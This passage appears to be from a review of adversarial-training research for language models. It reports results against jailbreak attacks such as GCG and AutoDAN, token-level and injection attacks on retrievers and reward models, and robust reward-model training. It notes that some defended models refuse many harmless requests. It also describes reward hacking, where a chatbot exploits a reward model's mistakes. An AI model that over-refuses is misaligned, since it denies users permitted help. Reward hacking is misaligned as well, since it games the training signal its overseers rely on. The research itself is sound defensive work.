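An average of adversarial losses can look good even if the model fails badly on a few requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the embedding attack unchanged and replace the average with a worst case over nearby distributions of the training examples. A limit on the KL divergence determines what counts as nearby. The part of the resulting loss that depends on the examples is

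$$T \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/T}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on example $i$. Each example's influence on the update is proportional to $e^{L_i/T}$. For losses of 1 and 3, the harder example receives 73% of the weight at $T = 2$ but only 55% at $T = 10$. The method, called WARDEN, adjusts $T$ during training, either by learning it or by solving for its best value at each update.

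Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to existing methods on four models and averaged the success rates of direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral-7B, the average fell from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT and from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO. On Zephyr-7B, it fell from 7.5% to 3.9% for CAT and from 1.3% to 0% for MixAT. On Llama-2-7B, it fell from 10.6% to 6.5% for CAT and was already 0% for CAPO.

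The clearest gain is for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the model still answered 95% of simple harmless requests. Some of the other gains look more like excessive refusal. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut attack success from 6.3% to 0%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 100% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues call this the main exception, but on Zephyr-7B, the version that cut CAPO's attack success from 22.6% to 12.1% answered 47.5% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

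The tests also leave out PAIR, TAP and the paraphrasing attack used in MixAT, all of which had worked against CAT. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard training examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

### Low-rank defences and cheaper gradients

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, return to classification, including of IMDB reviews, but with much larger models. They start from LAT, where eight PGD steps take about two thirds of the computation. Their method freezes the model and trains only a small correction to its internal vectors, restricted to a few directions. It finds the perturbation using a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from its feed-forward layers.

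On IMDB, GCG changed the answer on these percentages of texts:

| Model | No defence | R2D2 | LAT | CAT | Low-rank method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 58 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99 | 35 | 10 | 35 | 26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 19 | 14 | 19 | 33 |

The low-rank method trains about 0.01% of the parameters and uses 30% less computation per update than LAT, but it is less robust on all three models. Its weakest result against random added tokens was on Qwen-2.5-3B, where the attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 3% for CAT.

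In a side experiment, He and colleagues removed a quarter of the feed-forward neurons from Pythia-1.4B in different ways and used each reduced copy to compute perturbations. When they kept the neurons that mattered most to the loss, GCG succeeded on 33% of texts, compared with 26% when they used the full model. When they removed neurons at random, which badly damaged the gradient, GCG succeeded on 95%, almost as often as without any defence. This is one model and one dataset, but it is good evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters for defence. The chat-model studies did not test this with random noise.

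### Models that score text

Tamber and colleagues train three kinds of text-scoring models. A retriever finds candidate passages for a search query, a reranker sorts them, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained. An attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage outscores every relevant one, so the test doesn't require anyone to judge what counts as harmful.

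Their single gradient step in the embeddings, taken from a random start, is much closer to the 2016 method than to the ten steps of CAT. The table compares training on these perturbations with ordinary training. HotFlip is a token-level attack, and the figure in brackets is the average number of edits it made. Sentence injection inserts unrelated sentences and succeeds if a text's score rises:

| Model | HotFlip: ordinary | Perturbed | Injection: ordinary | Perturbed | Task quality: ordinary | Perturbed |
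|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16) | 100% (17) | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Reranker | 97.9% (62) | 97.6% (76) | 21.1% | 20.1% | 61.5 | 62.2 |
| Reward model | 95.3% (94) | 92.7% (123) | 2.3% | 2.0% | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Task quality, averaged over standard benchmarks, rose for the retriever and the reranker, so the perturbations still work as a regulariser ten years after the IMDB experiments. As a defence, they mostly made attacks slower. The attacks' high success rates are partly due to their large budget, but fooling the reward model took only about 30% more edits than before.

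Larger radii made all three kinds of model more resistant to token changes, though the effect was weaker for the reward model. They had no reliable effect on resistance to injected text, and the reranker became somewhat more vulnerable to passages that repeat the query. Training directly on injected sentences worked far better against injected text, cutting the success rate of such sentences on the reranker from 21.1% to 0.2%.

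A chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained a more robust reward model using embedding perturbations, token swaps, injected text, and misspellings and similar edits, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B. An AI judge preferred the resulting chatbot in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker penalty on departing from the original chatbot, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Both differences are statistically significant, and the chatbots trained with the robust reward model also tended to drift less from their starting point. The experiment did not test embedding perturbations separately, so they may have contributed only a small part of the gain.
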